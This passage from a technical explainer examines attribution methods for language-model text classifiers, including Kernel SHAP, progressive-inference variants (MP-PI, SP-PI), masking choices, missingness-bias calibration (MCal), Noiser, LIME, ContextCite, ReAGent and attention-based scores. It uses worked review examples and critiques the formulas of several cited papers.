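Suitably correlated samples can even have a lower variance than independent ones, which is the idea behind *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019). Permutation SHAP, another established method, also uses nested coalitions. It adds features one at a time in a random order, runs the model after each addition, and averages each feature's contributions over several orders. Mayer and Wüthrich prefer a paired version of it to paired Kernel SHAP on theoretical grounds, but Musco and Witter found Leverage SHAP consistently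 more accurate than Permutation SHAP in experiments.

Permutation SHAP can add features in any order, whereas an MP-PI pass can skip features but always adds the rest in reading order. To measure what "never" contributes to "dull", MP-PI therefore has to compare "never dull" from one pass with "dull" from another.

Reading order also limits the number of complementary pairs of coalitions, which greatly reduce Kernel SHAP's error. In each pair, exactly one coalition includes the last feature. A pass yields only one such coalition, so 20 passes can contain at most 20 pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values when features interact only two at a time and there are enough pairs to determine the scores. MP-PI's nested coalitions have no such guarantee.

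Correlation also complicates error estimates. Mayer and Wüthrich estimate the uncertainty of Kernel SHAP's scores from its samples, and in a small example their formula was accurate with 256 draws. The formula assumes independent draws, so applying it to MP-PI's pooled coalitions would probably understate the error. A safer approach is to adapt Covert and Lee's convergence check, which computes scores from separate batches of samples and measures how much the scores vary between batches. For MP-PI, each batch should consist of whole passes.

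### Describing coalitions by size and last feature

Besides being correlated, the coalitions come in the wrong proportions. The unweighted regression needs them to follow Kernel SHAP's usual sampling distribution, known as the Shapley distribution. Kariyappa and colleagues write its probability for size $i$ as

$$P^*_i = \frac{1}{C\, i(n-i)}, \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{i(n-i)}$$

Drawing masks from this distribution doesn't give the pool the same distribution, because each pass also adds all the smaller coalitions that lead up to the drawn one, and larger ones after it.

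To correct for this, Kariyappa and colleagues need to know how often each coalition will appear. They can't list all $2^n$, so they group coalitions by two numbers, the size $i$ and the position $j$ of the last feature kept. This is enough because the coalitions in a group are equally likely both in the target distribution and in the pool. The target probability of a group is

$$P^*_{ij} = P^*_i \binom{j-1}{i-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{i} \qquad \text{for } j \ge i$$

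and zero otherwise. The first binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the other $i-1$ features from the $j-1$ that precede feature $j$. For the three-word review the matrix is:

| | Last word: never | Last word: dull | Last word: moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word kept | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Two words kept | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The entry of 1/3 covers two coalitions, "never moving" and "dull, moving".

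A second matrix of the same shape, $P'$, gives the probabilities for drawing masks. To draw a mask, the program picks a group $(i, j)$ and keeps feature $j$, $i-1$ random features before it, and every feature after it.

The link between the two is a conditional distribution. Given that the program drew group $(i,j)$, it gives the probability that a random coalition from the pass belongs to group $(k,l)$:

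$$P^\dagger_{kl|ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{i'} \dbinom{l-1}{k-1}\dbinom{j-l-1}{i-k-1} \Big/ \dbinom{j-1}{i-1} & \text{if } k < i \text{ and } l < j \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{i'} & \text{if } l \ge j \text{ and } k = i + l - j \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line covers coalitions that appear before the model reaches feature $j$. For one of these to have size $k$ and end at $l$, the mask must keep $k-1$ features before $l$ and $i-k-1$ between $l$ and $j$. The second line covers the coalitions from feature $j$ onwards, where nothing is random because the mask keeps every feature.

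In the six-feature example, the sampled coalition $\{1,3,4\}$ belongs to group $(3,4)$, along with $\{1,2,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$. Each pass from this group yields five coalitions. The smallest is $\{1\}$ for two of the three masks and $\{2\}$ for the other, so $\{1\}$ has probability 2/15 and $\{2\}$ has probability 1/15.

Kariyappa and colleagues write the first line with $\binom{j-l}{i-k}$ instead of $\binom{j-l-1}{i-k-1}$. This appears to be a counting error, because it treats feature $j$ as optional even though the mask always keeps it. With their formula, the probabilities for group $(3,4)$ add up to 17/15 instead of 1. An earlier version of the formula, for masks without the added features, has the same problem.

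### Choosing the masks and correcting the weights

Writing the matrices as long vectors, Kariyappa and colleagues express the distribution of coalitions in the pool as

$$P^D = P' P^\dagger$$

They then choose the mask probabilities that bring it as close as possible to the target:

$$P' = \arg\min_{P'} \big| P' P^\dagger - P^* \big| \qquad \text{with all } P'_{ij} \ge 0$$

The solution depends only on the number of features, so a developer can compute it once for each text length and reuse it for any model. $P'$ has 90 entries for ten sentences and 39,800 for 200 words. For 200 words, $P^\dagger$ has about 1.6 billion entries, many of them zero.

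Usually no choice of $P'$ matches the target exactly, so the regression also weights each coalition by

$$w = \frac{P^*}{P^D}$$

A coalition that appears twice as often as it should then counts half as much each time.

In the three-word review, if the four possible texts are equally likely, "never" appears in two passes and each of the other five coalitions between the empty and the full review appears in one. The target gives all six the same probability, so each copy of "never" needs half the weight of the others. With both copies in the pool at that weight, the regression gives exactly 7/6, 1/6 and 5/3.

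However, the formula for $P^D$ doesn't produce this weight. Dividing by $i'$ gives each pass the same total influence, although a pass that yields three coalitions contributes three times as much to the pool as a pass that yields one. For the four texts, the formula gives scores of about 1.03, 0.23 and 1.73. The error is small here, but extra passes wouldn't remove it. The simplest fix is to skip the division and compare the target with the expected number of coalitions of each kind. These two problems may have affected Kariyappa and colleagues' results if their code follows the printed formulas.

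It is also doubtful that the Shapley distribution is the best target for the mask probabilities. Any distribution that covers every coalition can lead to Shapley values if the weights are right, and the choice then affects only the variance. Leverage SHAP, for example, samples all sizes equally. *Adalina* (2026) derives the optimal size distribution for the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, and it is proportional to

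$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{s(n-s)}}$$

for coalitions of size $s$. With ten features, this gives size 1 a probability of 15% and size 5 a probability of 9%, a compromise between Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. None of these results takes nested coalitions into account. For MP-PI, a better aim would be to choose the masks that minimize the error of the final scores, which isn't the same as minimizing the distance to $P^*$.

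### The shortage of coalitions with the last feature

Under the Shapley distribution, each feature belongs to a randomly drawn coalition with probability 1/2, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely and each feature is in exactly one of them. Covert and Lee prove this in an appendix.

MP-PI can't include the last feature in close to half of its coalitions while also getting many coalitions from each pass. A pass that yields $m$ coalitions includes the last feature in only one of them, a share of $1/m$. To reach one half, the passes would have to yield two coalitions each on average, which would remove most of MP-PI's advantage over Kernel SHAP.

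Other late features have the same problem to a lesser degree. The second-to-last appears in at most two coalitions per pass, and the third-to-last in at most three. If a developer draws masks for a ten-sentence review with Kernel SHAP's probabilities, the first sentence appears in about 59% of the resulting coalitions and the last in about 15%.

The weights have to make up for this. Suppose every pass yields $m$ coalitions. The one with the last feature has to carry as much weight as the other $m-1$ together, so with $m = 6$ it weighs five times as much as a typical one of the others. Uneven weights make a sample less informative, and the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is

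$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Giving half the total weight to one coalition per pass, and dividing the other half equally among the rest, makes the effective size

$$\frac{4(m-1)}{m}$$

per pass. This is 2 for $m=2$ and 3.3 for $m=6$, and it never reaches 4. Any further variation in the weights lowers it. By this measure, one pass of MP-PI is worth fewer than four runs of Kernel SHAP, even if it yields 50 coalitions. The measure is crude because it assumes independent errors, and nested coalitions might do better or worse. But it suggests that counting coalitions greatly overstates MP-PI's efficiency on long texts.

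The last feature's score is probably the least certain because it depends on one prediction per pass, and long passes measure its effect mainly when much of the text is already present. This could matter in practice because reviewers often put their verdict in the last sentence. A developer who doubts a late score could run a few extra coalitions that end with that feature and include little else.

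### How much the optimized masks help

Kariyappa and colleagues used two tests to compare the optimized masks with masks drawn directly from the Shapley distribution. Both tests start from a fully masked text and add the features back one at a time while tracking the probability of the correct class. The activation study adds the highest-scoring features first, so a larger area under the curve (AUC) is better. The inverse study adds the lowest-scoring features first, so a smaller AUC is better.

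| Dataset | Activation, optimized | Activation, Shapley | Inverse, optimized | Inverse, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.9697 | 0.9696 | 0.6128 | 0.6263 |
| SST-2 | 0.9562 | 0.9461 | 0.4261 | 0.4307 |
| AG-News | 0.8669 | 0.8758 | 0.5957 | 0.5958 |
| Twitter-Finance | 0.8470 | 0.8560 | 0.6700 | 0.6842 |
| Twitter-Sentiment | 0.8866 | 0.8843 | 0.2733 | 0.2779 |
| Twitter-Emotion | 0.9320 | 0.9292 | 0.2144 | 0.2242 |
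| TrueTeacher | 0.9210 | 0.9198 | 0.3545 | 0.3702 |

In the activation study, optimizing the masks changed the AUC by about 0.01 or less, and made the result worse on AG-News and Twitter-Finance. In the inverse study, it helped on all seven datasets, by up to 0.016. These differences are smaller than the 95% confidence intervals for MP-PI's averages, which are ±0.007 to ±0.022 for the activation study and ±0.021 to ±0.035 for the inverse study. But if optimization made no difference, the chance of improvement on all seven datasets would be about 1 in 128, so there is probably a small benefit.

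Theory would predict a small benefit if both versions used the correcting weights, because the weights would remove most of the mismatch whichever masks the program drew. Kariyappa and colleagues don't specify whether both versions used them. The errors in the printed formulas could also have made the optimization less effective if they carried over into the code. Either way, a developer could skip the optimization with little loss and draw masks from the Shapley distribution, which takes a few lines of code and avoids solving a large optimization problem for every text length.

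The main comparison with other methods seems to mix results from optimized and unoptimized masks. Its SST-2 figures for MP-PI, 0.946 and 0.431, match the results for unoptimized masks in both studies. So do the activation figure for Twitter-Emotion (0.929) and the inverse figure for Twitter-Finance (0.684), while the other figures for these two datasets match the results for optimized masks. The discrepancies are at most 0.014, too small to affect MP-PI's ranking on any of these datasets.

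### Similarity to Kernel SHAP with a larger budget

Kariyappa and colleagues describe MP-PI's scores as approximations of SHAP values. To check this, they compared them with the scores from Kernel SHAP with $16n$ samples, eight times the budget in their benchmarks. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\cos(\phi, \psi) = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i \psi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \psi_i^2}}$$

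They plotted the distribution of similarities for each dataset and report that it was high for most of them, without giving averages.

High cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both methods force the scores to add up to the same total. For "Never dull, moving", scores of 1 for all three words have a similarity of 0.85 to the exact Shapley values, although they contain no information about the words. The scores after two passes in the earlier example have a similarity of 0.83, even though "dull" scores −2 instead of +0.17.

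The reference scores are also only estimates. Musco and Witter measured a 12% squared error for plain Kernel SHAP on their Communities data with $10n$ samples, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Errors should be smaller with $16n$ samples, but scores may be harder to estimate for reviews with strong interactions.

A more informative test would include Kernel SHAP with $2n$ samples. If its scores were less similar to the reference than MP-PI's, that would show that intermediate predictions bring the scores closer to Shapley values for the same budget. Kariyappa and colleagues don't report this comparison. MP-PI's better results in their benchmarks don't show this either, because a method can do well on those tests by ordering the features usefully, even if its scores are far from Shapley values.

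The paper gives two reasons why MP-PI's scores differ from Shapley values: the samples are correlated, and an intermediate prediction may not match the model's output on the equivalent masked text. More passes reduce the effect of correlation, but they can't fix the mismatch, because it changes the quantity that MP-PI measures.

With correct weights and unlimited passes, MP-PI would converge on the Shapley values for a slightly different way of removing text than ordinary masking. Missing features before the last kept feature become mask tokens, and the text ends after that last kept feature (assuming that step 4 always keeps the first of several repeated predictions). This is the same as ordinary masking when the coalition includes the final feature. For all other coalitions, which make up half of the Shapley distribution, the model receives a shorter text.

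The shorter texts can distort the scores if the head's output depends on length. Suppose that the positive logit rises by 0.1 with each sentence of a ten-sentence review, whatever the sentences say. SP-PI adds 0.1 to every score. In the Shapley average, the rise at each position is shared equally among the sentence there and all those after it, because whichever of them joins first brings it about. The first sentence therefore gets 0.1/10 = 0.01, and the last gets

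$$0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + 1\right) \approx 0.29$$

Kernel SHAP avoids this distortion when its masked texts all have the same length. The repeated predictions that MP-PI discards would show whether a classifier has such a drift, because they record how the logit changes when the model reads only mask tokens.

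## What stands in for the removed text

Kernel SHAP and MP-PI need the model's output on texts with some words missing. A language model can't leave a position blank, so the developer has to fill the gap, close it, or end the text before it, and this choice affects every score.

### One word removed in seven ways

Take the sentence "I did not enjoy the ending", and suppose that a sentiment model gives it a positive logit of −2. To score "not", the developer could remove it in any of these ways:

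| Method | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Delete the word | I did enjoy the ending |
| Insert a filler | I did ... enjoy the ending |
| Insert a special token | I did (special token) enjoy the ending |
| Zero the word's embedding | six positions, with a vector of zeros in place of "not" |
| Block attention to the word | the original sentence, but later words can't draw on "not" |
| Try plausible replacements | I did really enjoy the ending; I did not enjoy the ending |
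| Cut the text off | I did |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence, but "I did enjoy the ending" is emphatic praise. If the logit is −2 for the original text and +2.5 after the deletion, "not" scores −2 − 2.5 = −4.5, partly because deleting it makes "did" emphatic. Deleting other words would break the grammar. Deletion also moves every later word to an earlier position.

Replacing removed text with a filler keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, but the filler has a meaning of its own. Kariyappa and colleagues use "..." for Kernel SHAP and MP-PI, and in a review three dots can suggest hesitation or sarcasm. If a feature is a sentence, the developer must also decide whether to replace the whole sentence with one filler or each token with its own, which could leave a row of twenty fillers unlike anything in an ordinary review.

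Most left-to-right models have no token that means "missing", so a special token may be less neutral than it seems. GPT-2's only special token marks the end of a text. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked words in 50 open models, preferring each model's token for unknown words and otherwise using its padding token. In many Qwen models the padding token also marks the end of a text, and in one Llama variant it also marks the end of a speaker's turn. For Qwen3-8B they used a token meant for padding images.

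Qin and colleagues state that this removes a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs, which seems doubtful. An end-of-text marker normally separates unrelated documents, so a model may treat "enjoy the ending" as the start of a new document. Masking the end of a review with padding creates another problem. Hugging Face's GPT-2 classifier skips padding at the end of a text, so the review is effectively cut off.

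An embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before the first layer. No token has an embedding of zeros, so zeroing one gives the model an input from outside its vocabulary. GPT-2 also adds a position vector, so the input there still isn't all zeros. Blocking attention to the removed tokens is closer to literal removal. But attention weights must add up to 1, so the remaining tokens get larger weights, and ordinary training never blocks attention in this way.

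A second model can generate words that fit the gap, as in the attribution method ReAGent. The resulting texts look realistic, but the second model may put the removed word back. If the removed word is "not", and the model generates "not" 70% of the time and "really" 30% of the time, and "really" also gives a logit of +2.5, the average logit is −0.65. The score for "not" shrinks from −4.5 to −1.35 only because the word was easy to predict.

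Cutting the text off before "not" requires no replacement text, but it also removes "enjoy the ending", so it can't isolate the effect of "not" on the complete sentence.

### Missingness bias

Masked texts differ from a classifier's training texts, so its prediction can shift for reasons unrelated to the removed words. Researchers call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines it in image models, where developers often black out pixels, and shows that transformers allow a more natural way to leave out parts of an image.

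*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out and the tumour is left visible. Across many scans, masking pushes the predictions towards "healthy" even when it spares the central area where tumours are most likely.

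They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q_c \log \frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

Here $P_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $Q_c$ is the same share for masked inputs. The result is 0 if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If a classifier splits intact reviews evenly between two classes, a value of 0.17 means that it assigns about 78% of the masked reviews to one class.

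This measure can also count a loss of information as bias. If 60% of intact reviews get the label "positive" and masking leaves no useful words, the best guess is always "positive", yet the measure gives 0.51.

The bias can look like an effect of the words in an attribution. Suppose each masked sentence in a ten-sentence review lowers the positive logit by 0.2, regardless of its content. Adding any sentence back removes that 0.2 penalty, so every Shapley value is 0.2 too high. The ranking doesn't change, but a neutral sentence appears in green as support for the positive label. If the bias also depends on which sentences are missing, the ranking can change too.

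### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

One remedy is to retrain the classifier on masked inputs, but this is expensive and produces a different model. Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier alone and correct its logits. Their method, MCal, applies

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

to the list of logits $z$. For $m$ classes, $W$ and $b$ together hold $m^2 + m$ numbers, or six for a two-class sentiment model.

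MCal fits these numbers on pairs of intact and masked inputs, training the corrected output for the masked input to match the classifier's label for the intact one. The training problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall. At that solution, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the labels on intact inputs. The correction therefore removes the overall bias toward particular classes but doesn't force each masked text back to its original label.

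The bias varies with the amount of masking, so they recommend fitting a separate corrector for each masking level, such as 10% or 20% of the words, and using the one whose level is closest to the input's.

The Shapley axioms show how much this can change an attribution. If Kernel SHAP works on logits and a single corrector handles every input, linearity gives the corrected scores without another run of the model:

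$$\phi_i' = W\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector of feature $i$'s scores for all the classes, and $b$ cancels out. With one corrector per level, $b$ depends only on how much text is missing, so it adds the same amount to every feature's Shapley value. This shift can fix the misplaced zero in the ten-sentence example, but only $W$ can change the ranking.

### Results on images, tables and text

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three sets of medical images, three tables of patient data and two collections of medical exam questions. On one image set, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the gaps with the average pixel colour only reduced it to 0.097. On one table, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while built-in support for missing values raised it to 0.213.

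The text experiments prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The alternatives were dropping the words, blocking attention to them, and fine-tuning the model on questions with about half the words masked. Fine-tuning left a bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, compared with at most 0.027 on the images and less than 0.007 on the tables. Training a language model on masked text evidently doesn't always remove the bias.

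On MedQA, using a separate corrector for each masking level reduced the bias more than using a single corrector, and correction didn't lower accuracy at any level. The separate correctors seem to account for much of MCal's success, since a single one typically did worse than retraining. Retraining also sometimes did better in longer training runs on the tables.

It is less clear that correction improves explanations of text, because the test of explanation quality used brain scans. The test measured how much confidence the classifier kept when given only the highest-scoring regions, and both LIME and SHAP did better after correction. But if confidence was measured on the corrected classifier, part of the gain may come from the correction itself, which trains predictions on masked inputs to match those on intact inputs, however the regions are ranked.

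The paper's case study on text uses GPT-4o mini and a question about a cancer drug. After correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a well-known sign of that drug's toxicity, gained importance, while the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. According to the paper, experts would need to check this result, and it needs further tests of faithfulness. The corrected explanation makes more medical sense, but the model may in fact have relied on "suprapubic".

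### A trained symbol for absence

MCal corrects the output after the model has processed an unfamiliar input, whereas *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for making the input familiar to the model. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't teach it to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information, so when they replace a word, the change in output partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

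Masked diffusion models learn to reconstruct text after a random share of its tokens, anywhere from none to all, is replaced with a mask token. The mask token thus comes to mean "no information at this position". The paper applies this method in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

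The argument is convincing when the mask token fully replaces a word. It is weaker for the attributions that Steerling-8B produces, which use gradients along a path from the mask token's embedding to the real word's. The paper describes the states on this path as ones the model was trained on, but training uses only the two endpoints, not the blends between them. A classification head would also need its own training. If a developer fine-tuned a diffusion model only on complete reviews, the head would not have been trained on masked text, even though the layers beneath it had been.

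Steerling-8B processes text in blocks, and each token attends to its whole block and to earlier blocks. The prediction from a head at the end of a block would therefore depend only on the text so far. In principle, a developer could combine progressive inference with a trained mask token by treating each block as a feature.

Next-word training includes every prefix of every training text, so autoregressive models are trained on many texts whose continuation is missing. The claim that they have no trained form of absence therefore applies only to gaps within a text.

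### Small noise instead of removal

Noiser avoids removal altogether by adding a small amount of noise to each word's embedding. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, set the amount as follows:

1. Draw a random vector $\mathbf{n}$, with each entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each token $i$, search for the largest number $k_i$ such that adding $k_i\mathbf{n}$ to its embedding leaves the model's top prediction unchanged.
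3. Take the smallest of these numbers, $k_{\min}$, and add $k_{\min}\mathbf{n}$ to one token at a time.
4. Score each token by the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

The method uses ten noise vectors to make the scores more consistent. Because the most sensitive token determines $k_{\min}$, the noise should be too weak to change the prediction, whichever token it is applied to.

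Noiser's evaluation covered six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and three next-word tasks: completing facts, linking related words across a distracting sentence, and continuing Wikipedia texts. The faithfulness score compares each method with random attributions on a log scale, so 0 means no better than random. Noiser beat all nine alternatives on every task with every model. Its average scores on the three tasks were 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58, against 0.59, 3.01 and 3.67 for the best alternative on each. The test blanks out parts of the embeddings, which may favour a method that, like Noiser, disturbs embeddings.

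On the factual task, fixing the noise scale at 1 lowered the average score from 1.81 to 1.09. Scaling the noise by its expected length, which needs no search, scored 1.72 and did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models.

In another test, a larger model had to guess the predicted word from the top-scoring half of the prompt's words. It guessed correctly 45% of the time with Noiser's scores and 51% of the time with scores from occlusion, which removes each part of the input in turn. The test measures whether the words are informative to a second model, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

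Noiser measures how sensitive the prediction is to slight noise in a word's embedding, rather than the effect of removing the word. A word can matter a great deal even if slight noise doesn't change the prediction. The method needs access to embeddings, and none of the three tasks it was tested on used a classification head. On a long, one-sided review, noise on a single token may never change the label. The search for a noise scale appears to stop at 1, since ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1 give the reported accuracy of about 0.001. If the label never changed, every token would get this maximum noise, which was one of the weakest settings in the factual test.

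### Unfinished text in SP-PI, and fillers as well in MP-PI

SP-PI inserts nothing, so the choice of filler can't affect it unless the developer uses a masked text for the starting value. It depends only on unfinished text, which the classifier's layers were trained on but its head usually wasn't.

MP-PI depends on both unfinished text and fillers. Kariyappa and colleagues list the validity of masked inputs as a limitation of their methods, but they use only one filler and don't measure how much it matters.

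The two kinds of missing text can combine badly. Return to the ten-sentence review in which each filler lowers the logit by 0.2. In MP-PI, a coalition of $i$ sentences ending with sentence $j$ contains $j - i$ fillers, because the text stops at $j$. Adding an earlier sentence replaces a filler and raises the logit. Adding a later one can bring new fillers with it and lower the logit. With unlimited passes, correct weights and no fillers in the empty text, the error in the score of sentence $k$ is

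$$0.2\left(1 - \sum_{r=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{10-r}\right)$$

The error is +0.18 for the first sentence and −0.39 for the last. The first six scores are too high and the last four too low, whereas in Kernel SHAP the same bias raised every score by 0.2. The errors add up to zero, so they can't be detected from the total. A closing verdict that should score +0.3 would get a negative score.

A simple check is to repeat MP-PI with a different filler and the same masks. If a sentence's score changes sign, it depends on the filler. This check doubles the computation, and the two fillers may agree only because they share a bias.

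### Calibration at each prefix length

MCal's correction could in principle be applied to intermediate predictions, with one corrector for each prefix length or fraction of the text. Sridhar and colleagues tested it only on inputs with randomly masked parts, so this use is untested. For SP-PI the corrected score would be

$$\phi_i' = (W_i p_i + b_i)_c - (W_{i-1} p_{i-1} + b_{i-1})_c$$

where $c$ picks out the target class. Fitting would be cheap, because a single pass over a training review supplies a prediction at every length, along with the final label to match. Leaving the last prediction uncorrected would keep the scores tied to the classifier's real output. For MP-PI, the correctors would have to depend on both the number of features kept and the position of the last one, which makes 55 combinations for a ten-sentence review.

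The offsets $b_i$ would remove a drift that is common to all reviews, such as a logit that rises with length. But the scaling could give a neutral sentence a nonzero score. Suppose the correctors multiply the logit by 0.5 after one sentence and by 0.6 after two, because later predictions are more reliable. If the raw logit is 2.0 after the first sentence and a neutral second sentence leaves it there, the corrected logit rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The neutral sentence then scores +0.2 only because the multiplier is larger later in the review.

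Correction also works only from the logits. In a two-class GPT-2 model, these are two numbers computed from a 768-number vector, so much of the vector's information about the prefix may be lost. A developer could instead fit a new head to the full vector at each length, without changing the layers or the final prediction. However, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that a classifier fitted to a model's internal vectors can find information that the model never uses. The new heads might predict the label from prefixes much better, but their scores would then describe what can be inferred about the label from the text, not necessarily what the original classifier relied on.

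## Other attribution methods and what they need

Many users can't read or correct a classifier's intermediate predictions. Other attribution methods differ widely in the access they need and in how many times they run the model.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each feature from the full text in turn and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes one run for the full text and one for each feature, or $n+1$ in all. The method is model-agnostic.

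For "Never dull, moving", the scores are 4 for "never", 4 for "dull" and 2 for "moving". They add up to 10, although the logit rises by only 3 from the empty text to the full one. Deleting either word of "never dull" removes the compliment, so both words get credit for it. Redundant cues get too little credit. In "Wonderful. Superb.", deleting one word lowers the logit only from 2.8 to 2.5, so each word scores 0.3. In a long review full of praise, it may seem that no single sentence matters.

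Leave-one-out and SP-PI both score the last feature by comparing the full text with the text minus its ending, so their scores for it agree, apart from any difference between masking the ending and cutting it off. For example, "moving" scores 2 under both methods.

### Fitting a linear model to shortened texts

LIME removes several features at once. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, applied it to a classifier that detects unsafe chatbot prompts:

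1. Make 1,500 copies of the prompt, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "unsafe".
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the words present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. LIME's default number of copies is in the thousands, however short the text.

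Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, propose a cheaper version called C-LIME. It uses 5 or 10 runs per feature and limits how many features it removes at once. That limit can change the scores a lot. Here are the results for "Never dull, moving" if the fit gives equal weight to every allowed text:

| Words removed at once | never | dull | moving | Sum |
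|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| At most two | 1.625 | 0.625 | 2.125 | 4.375 |
| Any number | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The top row shows the leave-one-out scores. As the fit includes shorter texts, the score for "dull" falls from 4 to 0. Each row correctly describes the model's behaviour over a different set of texts, so a user needs to know which set the scores cover.

In a test on news summaries, C-LIME identified influential passages better than LIME did with the same number of runs. Leave-one-out did almost as well as C-LIME. The test deletes the top-ranked passages from an otherwise complete text, which probably favours methods that remove little at a time.

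*ContextCite* instead removes each feature with probability one half. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) designed the method to find which sentences of a supplied document led a language model to make a particular statement. It converts the probability $p$ of that statement to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a linear model with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients (LASSO). If the fit includes all eight versions of the three-word review, a penalty that lowers the coefficient of "moving" from 1.5 to 1.25 also lowers that of "never" from 1 to 0.75. A coefficient smaller than 0.25 would become zero.

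The penalty lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are features. In one example, it needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. This works because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. But the sentiment of a film review is often spread over most of the text, so the penalty may erase many small but real effects.

### From paragraphs to words

C-LIME is part of MExGen, a framework that needs fewer model runs because it scores large units of text before small ones. For example, it scores paragraphs, then splits the highest-scoring paragraph into sentences and the highest-scoring sentence into words, leaving the rest of the text in larger pieces.

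For example, a review with five paragraphs, each with four sentences of 20 words, has 400 words, so leave-one-out on single words needs 400 removals. If MExGen uses leave-one-out and splits one unit at each stage, it scores 5 paragraphs, then 4 paragraphs and 4 sentences, then 4 paragraphs, 3 sentences and 20 words. This takes 5 + 8 + 27 = 40 removals. With C-LIME instead of leave-one-out, MExGen would need 200 to 400 runs, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 for C-LIME on single words.

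Because MExGen splits only some passages, it can miss important sentences. If a paragraph contains strong praise and equally strong criticism, its total score may be close to zero, and MExGen won't split it. MExGen also splits the passages with the highest scores, not the largest absolute scores. Someone checking a misread review wants to find the sentences that counted against the label, and those have the lowest scores. With a two-class model, the user can get around this by explaining the other class.

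### Replacements from a second model

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words instead of deleting them. Their method explains a language model's next word and uses RoBERTa, a bidirectional model, to suggest replacements. At each step it replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the original next word. It then adds

$$\log\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

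to the running score of every replaced token and subtracts the same amount from the others. A fall of 0.4 therefore adds about 0.85 to the replaced tokens. A softmax turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The loop stops when the model still ranks the original word among its top three after RoBERTa has replaced the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens. A classifier would need a stricter rule, because with two or three classes the original class is always in the top three.

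The average number of steps ranged from 108 to 364 across six models, on inputs of about 35 to 50 tokens. With random replacement words, the method took thousands of steps. Each step requires one model run to measure $\Delta p$ and another to check the stopping rule. Zhao and Shan also average three repetitions, so one explanation probably takes several hundred runs or more. Because every score is positive, the scores can't show which words counted against a label.

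### Attention weights

Last-layer attention needs the least computation of the white-box methods. It takes the last layer's attention weights from the final position to each token and averages them over the attention heads, the parallel attention units in a layer. The model has already computed these weights, so the method adds almost no work.

Attention weights are a poor guide to influence. By the last layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so a large weight on "moving" may reflect the phrase before it. Attention rollout tries to account for this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollout still ignores the value vectors and everything else in the network that transforms them.

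Heads also differ in what they attend to. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example in which a model answers a question about the lengths of a kicker's field goals. One head concentrates on the three distances in the article, while two others concentrate on apparently unrelated text. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and scores a source $s$ as

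$$\phi_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's attention to that source. The coefficients come from a set of training examples in which the method removes random parts of the input and observes the effect. After that, a new text needs no removals at all. In their tests AT2 was about as accurate as methods that remove parts of every new text, and several times cheaper. For a small GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, there would be only 144 coefficients to learn.

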